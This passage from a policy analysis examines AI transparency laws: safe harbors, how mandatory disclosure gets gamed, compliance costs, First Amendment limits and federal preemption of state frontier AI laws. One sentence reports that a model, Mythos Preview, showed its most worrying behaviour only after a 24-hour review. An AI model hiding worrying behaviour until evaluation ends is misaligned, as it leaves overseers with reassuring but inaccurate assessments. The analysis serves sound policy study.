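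An AI law could copy this by shielding a company from penalties for a problem that it reports quickly and in good faith. It should also require certain tests in advance, so that a lab cannot avoid a bad result by not looking for it. The comparison is limited because a controller who reports a near miss risks some embarrassment, while a lab that reports a dangerous model may lose months of work on it. No legislature would or should promise immunity for serious harm, and a company has most reason to avoid making the worst findings, so regulators would still need whistleblowers and outside testers for those.

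### Gaming and false comfort

Compulsory publication can change behaviour even when the behaviour itself is not restricted. The best-known American case is the Toxics Release Inventory, which has required factories to publish their releases of listed chemicals since the late 1980s. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the first set of figures lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day it came out. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell furthest later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries did.

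The cuts in emissions partly reflected how factories reported them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the factories' figures with readings from government air monitors. Large drops in reported emissions did not always match similar drops in the monitor readings. The figures for lead and nitric acid, two closely regulated substances, also had an unusual distribution of first digits, which can mean that people adjusted or guessed the numbers. A regulator would need to see AI labs' logs to check their reports in a similar way.

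Publishing a measure can also distort the work being measured. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those two states with patients elsewhere, before and after publication. Surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients, who were less likely to raise their published death rates, and sicker patients did worse. A lab that had to publish how often its agents caused incidents might similarly move its riskiest experiments into a category the report didn't cover.

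Checking at random and using several measures at once would reduce gaming but not end it. A rough figure that an auditor checks is still more useful than no figure, as long as readers treat it as rough.

A subtler risk is that disclosure gives false comfort. Mythos Preview showed its most worrying behaviour only after Anthropic's 24-hour review, so a report filed on the day the review ended could have been accurate and complete but much too reassuring. Charnock and colleagues add that a lab might treat the required disclosures as the most it needs to do, or cite a rival's weaker practices as evidence that its own are good enough. If officials accept reports without replying, a company can also claim that the government saw its plans and did not object. A regulator should therefore have to state which claims it has checked.

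### Cost and smaller developers

A short report would cost a large lab very little, especially after the first year. Suppose a report takes ten people who each cost $500,000 a year, for a total of $5 million. That is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion, 1% for one at the $500 million threshold in the state laws, and 25% for a start-up with $20 million.

Audits cost more than reports, and they can hurt companies near a threshold. After the Enron scandal, Congress required listed companies with at least $75 million of shares in public hands to have auditors check their financial controls. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) offers a good comparison between companies just above that line and otherwise similar ones just below it. The rule roughly doubled audit fees and, on balance, lowered the market value of small companies. The study concerned accounting, but an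 annual audit of an AI lab's code reviews and logs is unlikely to be simpler.

Every serious proposal exempts small developers in some way, but "small" is hard to define. A revenue test misses a rich lab that sells nothing. Republican sponsor Scott Franklin says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that the FRONTIER Act instead ties coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development. That test suits internal use much better, because a lab that automates its research has to pay for computing whether or not it sells anything. Companies just below the spending threshold would have a reason to stay there, but few frontier labs could compete if they did.

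Cost is therefore a strong objection to auditing small companies frequently, but a weak objection to requiring a one-page report from OpenAI each quarter. Filing similar reports in three states is a nuisance for the large labs, and a common form would remove most of it.

### What American law allows a government to demand

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it, and it protects companies too. A lab can therefore go to court to challenge a law that compels it to publish something, and the result may depend on which of three tests the judge applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains how the tests differ.

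- **Strict scrutiny** is the default for a law that dictates what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
- ***Central Hudson* review** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review** is the easiest to pass. The required statement must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome.

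The last test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer, Philip Zauderer. He advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. For years judges used the same reasoning to uphold all sorts of rules requiring businesses to disclose facts, but some have recently become less willing to.

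The most important warning for AI laws is a court decision about social media. California had required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation, harassment and other content. A district judge upheld the law under *Zauderer* because the platforms only had to describe their existing policies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed that ruling in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024). The panel held that the reports on these categories were probably not commercial speech, so strict scrutiny applied and the requirement would probably fail. It did not decide whether California could still require platforms to disclose their terms of service and describe in general how they enforce them.

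The Ninth Circuit thought that the reports required by California's AB 587 forced companies to reveal opinions on contentious political issues. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (Goldman, 2024) notes that the Supreme Court, by contrast, seems to be moving towards treating all compelled corporate speech as commercial. Lower courts have not yet settled the question.

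xAI's challenge to the training-data law is the first major test for AI. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use, a line of reasoning that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, sets out at length. But he applied *Central Hudson* instead of the gentler *Zauderer* test, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The company has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the free-speech group's brief in support of transparency, which argues that the public needs this information because large technology companies control access to it.

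Bernal's reasoning fits internal models poorly because customers cannot buy them, so a published report on one has a weaker link to any purchase. A state could answer that the internal model helps to build the next product, or that investors and customers want to know how the company works. Both arguments are reasonable, but no appeals court has ruled on them.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements. By that standard, legislators can fairly safely ask for the date a model went into use, the share of code changes that people reviewed and the results of a named test. Requiring a public statement of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is much riskier, because the company would have to give an opinion on a disputed question.

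A requirement to report to a regulator is easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than a requirement to publish, because the company does not have to address the public. Courts have long let agencies demand information from the businesses they oversee. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's free-speech objection to filing reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because the agency was the only audience. Sending reports to an official does not always save a requirement, however. The reports in *X Corp.* went to California's attorney general, who then had to publish them. In another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement to write reports on the risk that children would see harmful material online. The court said this "deputizes covered businesses into serving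 as censors for the State", as quoted by AEI, a conservative think tank.

A requirement to report confidentially on research automation would not require a lab to judge anyone's speech, so it should survive a legal challenge more easily than either of those laws. But it could weaken a public disclosure requirement, because a company could argue that the state already gets what it needs in private and that publication goes further than necessary. A legislature that wants both should explain how the public, and not just the regulator, would use the published figures.

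### Washington's attempts to override state laws

Even a state law that satisfies the First Amendment may not last, because Congress can override it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* presents a single federal standard as a way to reduce the burden on companies, which is one argument for an override. But it also finds that the state laws that passed were modest and mirror what the industry already does. Those laws therefore probably impose little burden.

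Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws have failed repeatedly. The Senate defeated one in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and an effort to add one to the annual defence bill that December appeared to have failed too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI rules. As a result, the attorney general issued a memo in January announcing a team of government lawyers to challenge those rules (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026).

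The order does not cancel any state law. The Commerce Department must first refer a law to the task force, which must then sue and persuade a court to block it, according to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. In April the Justice Department joined an xAI lawsuit against a Colorado law, apparently the first such intervention since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department objected that the law forced companies to build "woke DEI ideology" into their products. That objection does not obviously apply to a report on how a lab uses its own models.

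A draft of the order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national standard for AI reporting and disclosure, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. If such a standard replaced the reports that states require, it could matter more to the labs than any lawsuit. But the commission normally regulates broadcasting and telecoms, and a court might well doubt its authority over AI research.

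Political pressure has worked faster. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House sent a letter opposing it. Fiefia later unseated a state senator, so the White House's opposition evidently did not ruin his career.

In March the White House asked Congress for a law that would replace state rules without creating a new regulator (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws*, 2026). In June Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That month Jung argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that Congress would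 need votes from both parties to override state laws. The draft led to the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors introduced it in July and promised that it would replace a patchwork of state rules with a uniform national standard.

As of 8 December 2026, no federal statute overrode any of the three state laws on frontier AI. Democrats will control both houses from January, which makes a bill that only overrides those laws unlikely. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any AI bill must also survive a possible veto from a president who favours light regulation. A federal reporting duty may therefore pass only as part of a deal that also limits state regulation. Whether that deal would improve disclosure depends on whether it keeps the reports on internal use that the states now require.
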